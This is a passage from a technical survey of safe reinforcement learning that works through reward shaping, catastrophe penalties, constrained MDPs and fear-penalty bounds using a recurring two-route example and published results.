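Let P = 100, and let F be the true probability that the episode will end in catastrophe. F is 0.0199 at d1 and 0.01 at d2, and we can set it to zero at the start, where the agent has not yet chosen a route. Without shaping, the agent receives no penalty in 98% of its short-route episodes and loses 100 in the rest. With Φ(s) = −100F(s), it loses 1.99 every time it enters d1. On leaving d1, it gains 0.99 if it reaches d2 and loses a net 98.01 if it slips. These changes average zero, as do those on leaving d2, so the whole expected penalty for the short route falls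 on the move into d1, which commits the agent to that route.

The short route is still optimal after this deduction, since it returns 5.83 − 1.99 = 3.84, but the agent no longer has to wait for a slip to learn how much the route's danger reduces its return. This advantage is smaller if the agent has to learn F from its own catastrophes.

### Shaping as a head start

A result by Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how a potential can affect learning without affecting what is optimal. Consider two agents that store a separate Q-value for every state and action. One receives the shaping term. The other does not, but its initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). After a move with reward r, the first agent corrects its estimate in proportion to

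r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a).

The second agent's estimates are higher by Φ(s') in the next state and by Φ(s) in the current one, so its correction is

r + γ max [Q(s', a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

The two expressions are equal, so given the same experiences, the agents always make the same corrections and their estimates differ by Φ(s). They also behave identically if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, as in most common methods. A potential is thus a set of initial estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. Bahrpeyma warns against extending the equivalence to neural networks without qualification. The designer cannot easily set a network's initial value for each state, so adding the shaping term is more practical.

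The best choice of Φ is V*, the value function of an optimal policy. The expected shaped reward is then zero for every optimal action and negative for every other. In the two-route example, V* is 5.83 at the start, 6.83 at d1 and 3 at the first state of the long route. The first move of the short route therefore has a shaped reward of −1 + 6.83 − 5.83 = 0, and the first move of the long route has −1 + 3 − 5.83 = −3.83. The entire difference between the routes appears in the reward for the first move, so the agent doesn't have to learn it from rewards up to eight steps later.

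Ng and colleagues used this idea in a grid world where moves succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated V* as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and reported that potentials based on distances and subgoals can greatly reduce learning time.

A danger estimate contains only part of the information in V*. It marks states where the agent may be about to lose its future rewards, but it is zero in all safe states, so it cannot guide the agent there. How much it helps depends on the task. In Cart-Pole, the whole task is to avoid failure, so a good danger estimate is almost a complete guide.

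In the two-route example, the danger potential is misleading because V* is higher at d1 than at the start. Suppose all Q-values begin at zero and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target. If the agent never slips, it needs 37 trips along the short route before its estimate for that route exceeds 2, the value of the long one. With the danger potential and λ = 40, it needs 57. The early trips also give the short route a very low estimate, so the agent mostly takes the long route and tries the short one only when exploring at random. This reduces catastrophes, but only temporarily.

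### How much a good potential helps

The invariance theorem does not guarantee faster learning. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even if Φ equals V*, a standard algorithm is not told that it can act on the next reward alone, so it keeps exploring to learn about distant consequences. Their method therefore also shortens the agent's horizon. It multiplies the discount factor by a number m between 0 and 1, and compensates for the reduced weight on later rewards by adding (1 − m)γh(s') to the reward, where h is a guess at V*. As the agent gains experience, m rises to 1 and the added term falls to zero.

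A chain of ten states illustrates this. A guess based on the returns of a random policy allowed the agent to find the best policy with m at 0.5 or below. A guess based on a shortsighted policy kept the agent from finding it at m = 0.5, but not as m approached 1. Shortening the horizon therefore temporarily gives up the invariance guarantee. With a danger potential, an agent that looks only one move ahead would count the penalty of 40 for entering d1 but not the later reward that offsets it, so it would take the long route.

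Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved that prior knowledge can reduce the number of states an agent has to explore. Their algorithm keeps a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, but scales it by an estimate of V*. It also caps the learned values at a multiple of that estimate, so the agent can dismiss regions that cannot be worth visiting. For example, an agent that starts in the middle of a maze only has to search one half if the estimate shows that the other half leads nowhere. These gains come from the scaling and the cap, not from an added potential term, so they show the value of a good estimate of V* rather than of potential-based shaping itself. A danger estimate could at most rule out states where catastrophe is nearly certain.

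Experiments confirm that details irrelevant to the theorem, such as the initial Q-values, can decide whether shaping works. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent the exact V* as its potential on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when the initial Q-values were 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1. An agent whose initial values are too high has to try every action before it can recognize the good ones, while one whose initial values are too low may stick with the first mediocre action it tries.

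They also shifted the potential of every nonterminal state by the same amount, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In Cart-Pole, they used a potential that increased as the pole became more upright, which makes it a simple danger potential. Agents whose potentials were unshifted or shifted upward reliably learned faster and reached better policies than agents without shaping. When the shift was downward, performance stayed close to zero.

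The refund is a plausible explanation. Lowering all potentials below zero gives the agent a large positive reward whenever an episode ends, and in Cart-Pole an early ending is a failure. In Mountain Car, a car must build up enough speed to climb a hill, so an early ending is a success, and a downward shift gave the best results. Müller and Kudenko also observed agents being drawn to endings in a grid world with a reward of −1 per step. With large negative potentials, some agents learned very quickly, while others got stuck returning to a state where an earlier episode had run out of time.

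This matters for danger potentials because −λF is never positive. Early in learning, an agent that slips from d1 receives a reward of 39, while one that moves on to d2 receives −1 and has not yet learned that the refund will follow. If the agent could choose between the two, it might prefer slipping until it had learned more. Using λ(1 − F) for nonterminal states would remove the refund for slipping from states with F = 1, but the agent would then lose λ on reaching the goal. In tasks that can end in either success or failure, no single shift of the potential makes both outcomes look right early in learning.

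### Shaping the danger estimate itself

A potential can also help train the danger estimate. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests self-driving software by steering the surrounding vehicles into situations where the software crashes although a crash was physically avoidable. The system needs a running estimate of collision risk, but collisions are too rare for it to learn one quickly. The researchers therefore trained the estimate like a value function, with a reward of 1 for a collision, and added a potential equal to a constant divided by the distance to the nearest adversarial vehicle. The network gets feedback whenever that distance changes instead of only when vehicles collide.

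Shaping lowers the learned values by Φ(s), so *ScenePilot* adds Φ(s) back afterwards to recover the risk. This step relies on the exact size of the shift, not just on the order of policies. The recovery can only be approximate, because the network's output is between 0 and 1. If the true risk is 0.3 and the potential is 0.5, the network should learn −0.2. The lowest value it can output is 0, which gives a risk of 0.5 when the potential is added back.

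Ruan and colleagues report that the complete system raised the collision rate in its tests by 6.2 percentage points, and that training driving software on the resulting scenarios reduced later crashes. These figures are for the whole system, including its model of what is physically avoidable, so they don't measure the shaping's contribution separately.

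## The case for a penalty large enough to make the optimal policy safe

When the task reward undervalues a catastrophe, potential-based shaping does not correct the error, and a fear penalty corrects it only if the designer happens to choose a large enough weight. Other researchers assume that the optimal policy should change if it leads to catastrophe, and they work out how large a penalty is needed to change it. Most of them apply a one-time penalty P to the catastrophe itself rather than penalizing the states before it.

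In the two-route example, the short route ends in catastrophe with probability 0.0199, so each unit of the penalty P lowers its expected return by 0.0199. The long route never incurs the penalty. Without it, the short route's expected return is 3.83 higher, so the long route becomes optimal once P exceeds 3.83 / 0.0199, or about 192.5.

Above that threshold, the size of P no longer matters. The agent takes the long route and collects 2.00 whether P is 200 or 200,000, so a designer who doesn't know the threshold can choose a very large P. By contrast, a fear penalty also penalizes policies that pass through danger states but never have an accident, so raising its weight can keep changing which safe policy is best.

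### Why a finite cost is enough

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that such a threshold exists for a broad class of deterministic systems, in which the state and action fully determine what happens next. The proof starts from the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which some policy avoids failure forever. Every state outside the kernel is either catastrophic or irrecoverable. The car in the earlier example is inside the kernel at 30 meters from the pedestrian and outside it at 20 meters.

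Here, a value function is safe if every policy that is optimal under it never leaves the kernel and has the highest task return of all policies that stay inside. The second requirement rules out a penalty that keeps the policy in the kernel but reduces its task return more than necessary.

A simple comparison guarantees both. For a process that moves in steps, it is

(highest reward for a move that ends outside) + γ × (highest value outside) < (lowest reward for a move that ends inside) + γ × (lowest value inside),

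where the values inside are those of the best safe policy. If this holds, every step out of the kernel is worse than every step that stays in, so no optimal policy leaves.

A large enough P always makes it hold, provided that catastrophe follows within some fixed number of steps T from every state outside the kernel. Thomas and colleagues rely on the same assumption. Every path from outside then ends in catastrophe, so raising P pushes the values there down without limit. The values of safe policies stay where they were, because those policies never incur the cost. Massiani and colleagues derive a cost that is certain to be enough:

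P* = [R_doomed × (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_low] / γ^T.

R_doomed is the highest reward in an irrecoverable state, R_out and R_in are the two rewards in the comparison above, and V_low is the lowest value inside the kernel. The sum in brackets is the most an agent could gain by giving up on safety. Dividing by γ^T compensates for the discounting before the penalty applies, so the threshold grows exponentially with T.

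In one of the paper's examples, a robot drives along a shelf and loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it goes over the ledge, it falls for one unit of time, earns 1 during the fall and then breaks, which incurs a penalty P. A reward that comes one unit of time later counts for 37% as much. If the robot is at the ledge and the far end is five units of time away, driving there is worth −0.99. Falling is worth 0.63 − 0.37P, so falling is optimal unless P is above 4.42. The formula for continuous time gives the same number, although in general it may overstate the penalty needed.

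The threshold would be only 1.63 if the robot were penalized at the ledge instead of on the ground. Massiani and colleagues similarly conclude that when one irrecoverable state leads to another, it is better to penalize the earlier one. This supports penalizing irrecoverable states, but not danger states that the agent can still leave.

### Badly shaped rewards need larger costs

The threshold depends strongly on the designer's choice of task reward. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a simplified satellite that can fire a thruster toward or away from a planet. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and its task is to settle at a certain distance from the planet. They tried three task rewards, with a discount factor of 0.6.

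| Task reward | Catastrophe cost needed |
|---|---|
| 1 for resting at the target distance, 0 otherwise | Any positive cost |
| 1 for being within 1 unit of the target distance, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 for a speed of 2 or more, and a charge for using the thruster | 136 |

The first reward is already almost safe, because a satellite that is bound to fail can never earn it. A satellite can earn the second reward while speeding past the target on its way to a crash. The third penalizes speed and thruster use, which a satellite in trouble may need to recover, and failing ends those penalties. For the second and third rewards, the danger penalty must be about a hundred times the ordinary reward to make the optimal policy safe.

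Rewards inside the kernel and penalties outside it never raise the threshold and can lower it. A designer who knows roughly where the kernel lies can therefore choose a task reward that requires a smaller danger penalty.

The kernel is easy to find in principle. If the task reward is zero everywhere, any positive penalty leaves the values at zero inside the kernel and makes them negative outside it. An agent can therefore learn which states are irrecoverable from only a list of catastrophes.

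These results apply to exact value functions. In a neural network, lowering the values outside the kernel can also disturb those inside, and it is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety. The guarantee also assumes that the agent maximizes only the reward. Many algorithms add a bonus for random behavior, and with that bonus no finite penalty removes unsafe actions entirely. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can hamper exploration and cause numerical trouble, so the best choice is probably the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy safe.

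### How chance raises the threshold

The theorem doesn't cover the two-route example, because an agent in d1 will probably never slip, so catastrophe isn't guaranteed within any fixed number of steps. A finite threshold still exists, but it depends on how rare the catastrophe is. If the chance of slipping were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the threshold would rise from 192.5 to about 1,990.

Massiani and colleagues expect their results to carry over if the kernel contains only states from which the agent can avoid failure with certainty. The long route meets this standard, but d1 and d2 don't. Some tasks have no such states. Every car journey carries some risk, for instance, so an agent facing a large enough P would minimize the probability of a crash even if that meant hardly driving. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to do harm in such cases and suggest a limit on risk instead.

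Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, addressed chance directly. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state, and they looked for the mildest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe. Their answer, the Minmax penalty, is

(R_min − R_max) × D / C,

or R_min if that is lower. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish from any state, counting only policies that are sure to finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For each pair of policies, one finds the state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences.

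The penalty replaces the reward for the move into the catastrophe. In the two-route example, that move already has a reward of −1, so the optimal policy changes when the reward falls below −193.5. In the formula, R_min is −1, R_max is 9 for the final step to the goal, D is the 8 steps of the long route, and C is the 0.0199 difference in safety between the routes. The Minmax penalty is therefore −10 × 8 / 0.0199, or about −4,020, which is far below −193.5.

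A penalty of −4,020 is large enough to make the optimal policy safe. But Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claimed to have proved that any milder penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. The example contradicts this. With a reward of −1,000 for the catastrophe, the short route returns −14.05 on average and the long route returns 2.00, so the optimal policy is safe at about a quarter of the supposed minimum penalty.

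On a more generous reading, the penalty must work for every task reward between −1 and 9. The worst of these gives 9 for each step on the short route and −1 for each step on the long one. Even with that reward, any penalty harsher than about −2,190 makes the optimal policy safe. The formula gives a harsher penalty than necessary because it allows for eight steps at the highest reward, while the short route has only four.

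The formula can be exact when the environment is deterministic. In the paper's illustration, the agent can stop immediately in an unsafe state or reach the goal in two steps, each with a reward of −1. The true threshold and the Minmax penalty are both −2. However, the formula is undefined when C is zero. This would happen if the two-route example had a second safe route, because two policies would then be equally safe.

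Later versions of *ROSARL* drop the claim. A 2024 workshop version by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues redefines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task rewards. D and C now provide only a lower and an upper bound on it. The paper also proves that estimating this penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

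### Learning the penalty from experience

Since D and C are hard to measure, the agent in the 2023 paper instead tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and the lowest and highest rewards it has received. It sets the penalty to the lowest of these four numbers minus the highest. This leaves out the division by C, which is harmless only if C is close to 1. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) makes essentially the same rule its main contribution and notes that the rule adds no settings to tune.

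In the two-route example, the rule would set a penalty of −10, far short of the −193.5 needed, because the lowest number on record is the step reward of −1 and the highest is 9. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect accidents to make the penalty larger over time by lowering the values of nearby states. But slips are so rare here that accurate estimates for d1 and d2 would still be 6.65 and 7.82, so the penalty would stay at −10.

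Accidents are much more frequent in the experiments. In the first, an agent crosses a grid with a lava pit beside its starting point. It receives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 per step, and a random action replaces its chosen one a quarter of the time. Fixed penalties near zero produced unsafe policies, while those near −5 slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced failures and learning time well. When the researchers increased the share of random actions, the penalty also grew, which led the agent to take longer, safer paths.

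The second experiment used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot had to reach a series of goals among hazards, and the researchers changed the task so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. They compared TRPO, a standard algorithm, with three variants. Two tried to keep a separate safety cost at zero, and the third used the learned penalty. TRPO and the first two variants collected high returns over short, risky episodes that often ended in a collision. The variant with the learned penalty failed far less often and still learned the task, though its returns were lower. In a simpler task with a single large obstacle, random actions made little difference to the failure rate.

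The improvement may come from the penalty's size rather than from the rule that sets it, since ordinary TRPO's penalty for a collision was only 1. Because accidents were common in these tasks, the results also give little evidence about rare ones, for which the rule sets the penalty too low.

### When some risk is acceptable

So far, the aim has been to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible. If a designer instead accepts a small risk in exchange for better performance, a fixed penalty no longer works. Suppose that the agent in the two-route example may end in catastrophe in at most one episode in 100. The best policy takes the short route as often as this limit allows, in 50.25% of episodes chosen at random, for a task return of 3.93. No value of P makes this the only optimal policy. The optimal policy always takes the short route if P is below 192.5 and always takes the long route if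 P is above 192.5. At exactly 192.5, the routes are equally good, so every mixture is optimal, including always taking the short route, which exceeds the limit.

Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a single decision between two actions. One action keeps the agent safe and earns nothing. The other earns 1 and leads to failure, and the penalty comes a step later. The agent takes the risky action with probability θ. With a discount factor of 0.1, the expected reward and the discounted risk are both 0.1θ. If the discounted risk may be at most 0.01, the best choice is θ = 0.1.

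With a penalty P, the agent instead maximizes 0.1θ − 0.01θP, which equals 0.1θ(1 − 0.1P). A penalty of 10 makes this zero for every θ. It is the only penalty for which θ = 0.1 is optimal, but it makes every other choice optimal too, from never taking the risky action to always taking it. The risk limit doesn't appear in the expression, so the penalty would be the same for a limit of 0.05.

Without a limit on risk, there is always an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, so a reward can't make a particular mixture the only optimal policy. This isn't a problem when the limit is zero, because the best policy then never leaves the kernel and doesn't need to randomize.

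### Learning the price of risk

The usual way to express a risk limit is a constrained Markov decision process. The designer adds a second signal, the safety cost, and asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays below a limit. Most algorithms turn this back into an ordinary problem by subtracting the cost, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. They learn this weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, during training:

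new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + step size × (measured cost − limit)).

The multiplier adjusts in the same way as λ in Hu and colleagues' driving system. In the two-route example, where a catastrophe counts as 1 toward the limit, it settles around 192.5. This is also the rate at which the best achievable task return increases as the limit is raised, so raising the limit from 0.010 to 0.011 would add 0.19 to that return.

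The penalty takes time to adjust. Suppose it starts at zero, the step size is 100, and the algorithm measures the risk exactly. The short route's risk exceeds the limit by 0.0099, so the penalty rises by 0.99 per update while the agent takes that route. The agent takes it in every episode until the penalty passes 192.5, which takes 195 updates. The agent then switches to the long route, the penalty falls by 1, and the agent switches back. Its average risk over many updates approaches the limit, but it is always following one of the two extreme policies.

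Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, try to reduce this lag and oscillation by temporarily adding to the multiplier when the agent exceeds the limit. The addition grows with the size of the violation and shrinks when small policy changes have a large effect on the cost, since a strong correction would then overshoot. It disappears when the agent is within the limit. They prove that the method therefore has the same solutions as the original constrained problem, in the sense of satisfying the same first-order conditions for an optimum.

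They tested it on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The table shows two of them. In one, a robot navigates among hazards, and in the other, a two-legged runner must not go too fast.

| Method | Navigation: return | Navigation: cost | Running: return | Running: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.79 | 23.7 | 2,008 | 15.5 |
| Plain learned multiplier (PPO-Lag) | 21.78 | 22.0 | 1,841 | 24.6 |
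| Multiplier with feedback control (CPPO-PID) | 6.36 | 25.1 | 2,798 | 24.2 |
| Adaptive penalty (EPO) | 20.19 | 24.6 | 2,102 | 10.9 |

In all four navigation tasks, CSPO had the highest return of any method that stayed within the cost limit. In the running task, several other methods had higher returns and also stayed within the limit. The agent can incur a cost many times per episode in these tasks, so the results show how well the methods keep the total cost within a limit rather than how well they prevent a single disaster.

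A limit on expected cost can also be the wrong requirement. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) object that it allows an agent to combine rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time. The half-and-half policy in the two-route example does this by taking a pointless detour in one episode and facing a real danger in the next. Moghimi and Ávila Pires instead limit the expected amount by which the cost exceeds a budget, so unusually low-cost episodes can't compensate for high-cost ones.

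In a navigation task, a version of their agent with an ordinary limit kept its average cost just below the budget but often went over it, sometimes by more than double. With the new limit, the agent hardly ever went over the budget, and its return was only slightly lower. If the cost is either 0 or 1, as in the two-route example, requiring almost no excess rules out the short route.

### Penalizing only the excess

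A fixed weight can enforce a risk limit if it applies to the excess over the limit instead of to each catastrophe. This is called an exact penalty. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) gives the usual condition that the weight must be at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier at the optimum, which is 192.5 in the two-route example. At exactly that weight, policies that exceed the limit tie with the best policy within it, so the weight should be slightly larger.

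The table compares three policies under different penalties, with a limit of 0.01. Each entry is the task return after the penalty.

| Penalty | Always long | Short in 50.25% of episodes | Always short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 per catastrophe | 2.00 | 2.43 | **2.85** |
| 250 per catastrophe | **2.00** | 1.43 | 0.86 |
| 250 × excess risk | 2.00 | **3.93** | 3.36 |
| 250 × excess risk, with a reward for staying below the limit | **4.49** | 3.93 | 3.36 |

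The third penalty makes the right mixture the only optimal policy because it is zero up to the limit and, beyond it, rises faster than the reward gained from the extra risk. But it is not an ordinary reward, because a single episode isn't enough to determine whether a policy exceeds a 1% limit. The algorithm has to estimate how often the policy causes a catastrophe, which is difficult if catastrophes are rare.

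The last row shows the penalty that Hazra and colleagues use, with its main setting, α, at 1. To avoid an abrupt change at the limit, their penalty gradually becomes a reward as the cost falls below it. They state the same exactness theorem for this version, but it doesn't hold in the example. Reducing the risk from 0.01 to zero loses 1.93 in task return but gains 2.49 from the penalty term, so the agent never takes the short route. A smaller α brings the optimum closer to the limit. At α = 0.01, the agent would accept a risk of 0.0074. Hazra and colleagues separately prove a bound on how far their method can fall short, which grows with both the weight and α.

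The condition is also hard to apply, because the largest multiplier is unknown until someone has solved the problem. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of earlier work on exact penalties and gives explicit weights for systems without noise. The penalty for a violation must exceed the reward for reaching the goal, so reaching the goal never makes up for a violation. That reward must also exceed the total running cost of any successful run, so finishing safely is always worthwhile.

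To find the largest running cost, they first solve easier versions of the task and start from the resulting policies. The two-route example meets the second condition, since the goal is worth 10 and the longest run costs 8. A penalty just above 10 would therefore be enough if there were no chance of slipping, but the 1% chance raises the required penalty to 192.5.

In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) keep the reward function the same but make the penalty for a further violation depend on the agent's record. They add a running total of past violations, z, to the state. On each step, they add Φ(z) − Φ(z') to the reward, where z' is the updated total. Φ is zero while the agent has stayed within the limit overall and rises ever more steeply as violations accumulate, up to a maximum slope. This replaces both a fixed penalty and a multiplier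 that changes during learning. They point out that every update to a multiplier changes the reward, and with it all the values the agent has learned.

If the two-route episodes formed one continuing task, the agent could mix the routes over time without choosing at random. It could take the short route while its record was good, then switch to the long one after a slip until its total violation had come down. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Yu and colleagues proved that the lost reward and the total violation both grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so their averages per step shrink toward zero.

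The added terms cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, except that the final potential need not be zero. An agent that ends with recorded violations therefore doesn't regain all the reward it lost to penalties, so the added terms can change which policy is optimal.

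## How much task return a danger penalty can cost

Lipton and colleagues give two theorems that bound how much a fear penalty can reduce task return, which a designer may want to know before choosing λ. Theorem 1 takes the danger estimate F as given, and Theorem 2 allows for errors in an estimate learned from data.

### A bound of λε

If a policy that is optimal for the task reward spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, then by Theorem 1, a policy that is optimal after the fear penalty is added has a task return at most λε lower. Return here is the average reward per step, or the discounted sum of rewards multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts it on the same scale.

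The proof rests on the fact that the agent could always have kept the original policy. Let J and J' be the task returns of the original and the penalized policy, and let ε and ε' be the shares of time they spend in danger. After the penalty, the original policy returns J − λε and the penalized policy returns J' − λε'. The penalized policy is optimal for this reward, so

J' − λε' ≥ J − λε, and therefore J − J' ≤ λ(ε − ε').

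Since ε' cannot be negative, the loss is at most λε. The theorem states only this weaker bound, but its proof contains the sharper one.

The argument requires few assumptions. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but the proof never uses this. F doesn't have to be accurate either, as long as ε and ε' stand for the average F that each policy collects. If training ends with a policy slightly short of the penalized optimum, the bound increases by that shortfall. The argument also works if returns and danger visits are both totals per episode.

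### λ as a price

The sharper bound means that the agent gives up at most λ of task return for each danger visit it avoids. Any policy that avoids still more danger must give up at least a further λ of task return for each additional visit avoided, or the agent would have preferred it.

In the two-route example, the long route earns 3.83 less task return than the short route and avoids an expected 1.99 danger visits per episode, a loss of about 1.93 per visit avoided. The table uses F = 1 in both danger states.

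| λ | Optimal route | λε | λ(ε − ε') | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Short | 3.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Long | 3.98 | 3.98 | 3.83 |
| 40 | Long | 79.6 | 79.6 | 3.83 |

At λ = 1.9, the long route is still slightly worse under the penalized reward, so the agent does not take it and loses no task return, although the bound λε allows a loss of 3.78. At λ = 2, the agent switches to the long route, and the bound is only 4% above the actual loss. When the routes tie, an agent that takes the long route loses exactly λε, so no smaller multiple of λε would be a valid bound in general.

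The Lagrange multiplier of a risk limit also measures the rate at which tightening the limit reduces the optimal return. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses the multiplier in a proof to bound the return lost by tightening a constraint.

In Theorem 1, ε has to count every visit to the danger zone, because the agent is penalized on each one. The theorem defines ε as the probability that the original policy "visits the states in the danger zone", which could be misread as the chance of ever entering danger during an episode. On the short route that chance is 1, which would give a bound of 2 at λ = 2, well below the true loss of 3.83.

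### When the weight is large

In *Adventure Seeker*, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 1 per step. Since λ is 40, the bound λε is informative only if ε is below 1/40.

The best policy for that game probably doesn't meet this condition. A rough calculation with γ = 0.99 suggests that it keeps the player about 0.05 below the edge. The player covers 0.01 per move, so the danger zone for k = 5 also begins about 0.05 below the edge. The original policy would then be in danger about half the time, and the bound would be around 20, even though the most anyone can lose in this game is 1.

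Comparing the penalized policy with a more cautious one gives a much tighter bound on the lost task return. The proof works with any policy in place of the original. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) uses this same generality when it subtracts a penalty from the reward and bounds how the resulting policy compares with every alternative. If some cautious policy's task return is G below the optimum and it spends a share ε_c of its time in danger, the penalized policy loses at most G + λε_c in task return.

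In the two-route example at λ = 40, comparing with the long route gives 3.83 + 0, which is exactly the loss. In *Adventure Seeker*, a player who turns back 0.1 below the edge gives up roughly 0.05 per step compared with the optimum and almost never enters danger, so the penalized policy loses little more than 0.05 per step. A very large λ therefore doesn't necessarily cause a large loss. If a danger-free policy exists, the loss never exceeds the gap in task return between that policy and the optimum, however large λ becomes.

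### Learning the danger estimate from data

In practice, the agent has only a learned estimate. Theorem 2 compares the policy that is optimal under this estimate with the policy that would be optimal under the true F. It bounds the average loss per step by a constant times

λ × (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_plan) × (v + ln(1/p))/N + (γ − γ_plan)/(1 − γ_plan).

N is the number of labeled states and p is the chance that the guarantee fails. The VC dimension, v, measures the fear model's flexibility as the largest number of inputs that models of its type can label in every possible way. γ_plan is the discount factor used in training, which may be smaller than the true γ.

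A smaller γ_plan makes the agent more shortsighted, which limits how far errors in the estimate add up but also makes it neglect later rewards. If γ is 0.99, training with 0.9 cuts the part of the bound that depends on N to a tenth and adds 0.9. This exchange is never useful where the bound is informative. Let A be the value of the bound when γ_plan equals γ. The whole expression then simplifies to

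1 + (A − 1)(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_plan).

If A is below 1, the bound is lowest without shortening the planning horizon. If A is above 1, shortening the horizon lowers the bound, but the bound stays above 1, the full range of the task return. Lipton and colleagues reach the same rule in their appendix, but they advise against reducing γ_plan to zero because A is only an upper bound on the error.

The N-dependent part of the bound has a large constant. The proof bounds the share of states that the fear model misclassifies by 3,200 × (v + ln(1/p))/N. With v = 100 (modest for a neural network), a 5% chance of failure and 100,000 labeled states, this bound is 3.3, or 330%. With λ = 40, the bound on the loss is then about 132 per step, while the penalized reward ranges only from −40 to 1. Bringing the loss bound below 1 would take more than 13 million labeled states.

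The 3,200 is not a law of nature. Lipton and colleagues cite Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, whose own constant is 1,800. Hanneke's result also applies to a different kind of learner, a majority vote among many classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data, whereas Theorem 2 assumes a single model with the fewest training errors. For a single classifier that fits all its training labels, Hanneke quotes an older bound:

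(2/N) × (v log₂(2eN/v) + log₂(2/p)).

It has an extra logarithm, so it is worse for extremely large N, but in the same numerical case it gives an error rate of 2.5%, about 130 times lower. Multiplying even this lower rate by λ = 40 gives about 1.

Both bounds assume that some model in the class fits every label, but danger labels break this assumption. The algorithm labels a state by what happened next, so d1 gets the danger label in about 2% of visits and the safe label in the rest. With noisy labels, the number of examples needed generally grows with the square of 1/e instead of with 1/e, where e is the tolerated excess error. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that the square can be unavoidable even without noise, if the true rule lies outside the class and the class has infinite "diameter"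 (roughly, its members can disagree on arbitrarily many inputs). The fear model also trains on batches that are half danger states, so a low training error doesn't imply a low error on the states the agent meets.

### Errors where the new policy goes

Theorem 2 requires the danger estimate to be accurate on the states visited by the policy trained against it, but the training examples come from earlier policies. More data of the same kind would compensate for a large constant, but it wouldn't fix this mismatch. Training against the estimate also favors policies that visit states where it is too low. If the fear model fails to detect the danger at d1 and d2, the short route carries no penalty, so the agent takes it.

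*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) measured a related effect, the loss from using an imperfect evaluator to pick the best of several trained policies. On a simulated walking task, this loss rose from 0.047 to 0.083 as the number of candidates grew from 8 to 32, because a larger pool offers more chances to pick a policy that the evaluator overrates. On a running task, the loss started at only 0.001 and fell, so the effect depends on the task.

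Lipton and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch in their appendix and add a correction term,

λ/(1 − γ_plan) × Σ |ω_new(s) − ω_old(s)|,

written here as a sum over states, where ω_old(s) and ω_new(s) are the shares of time that the policies before and after an update spend in state s. On the theorem's per-step scale, with γ_plan = γ, this comes to λ times the total change. If an update moves 1% of the agent's time from some states to others, the total change is 0.02, and with λ = 40 the correction is 0.8. The appendix argues that the changes shrink as learning proceeds. They needn't do so smoothly: near λ = 1.93 in the two-route example, a tiny revision of F can move the agent from one route to the other, which changes almost its entire distribution of visits.

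Even perfect accuracy on the new policy's own states isn't enough. Suppose the fear model is right about d1 and d2 but raises a false alarm in all seven states between the start and the goal on the long route. With λ = 40, the agent expects 5.83 − 79.6 = −73.8 from the short route and 2 − 280 = −278 from the long one, so it stays on the short route, where its estimate has no errors. Under the true F, the long route would have returned 2.00, so the agent loses 75.8 by Theorem 2's measure. Further data from the short route would never reveal the mistake. The proof doesn't cover this case because it compares values under two policies but controls the estimate's errors only on the states that one of them visits.

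In this example, the agent loses no task return. It still earns 5.83, and the 75.8 consists of fear penalties it could have avoided. Theorem 2 counts the true penalty as part of the return, so its "loss" includes both task reward and danger penalties.

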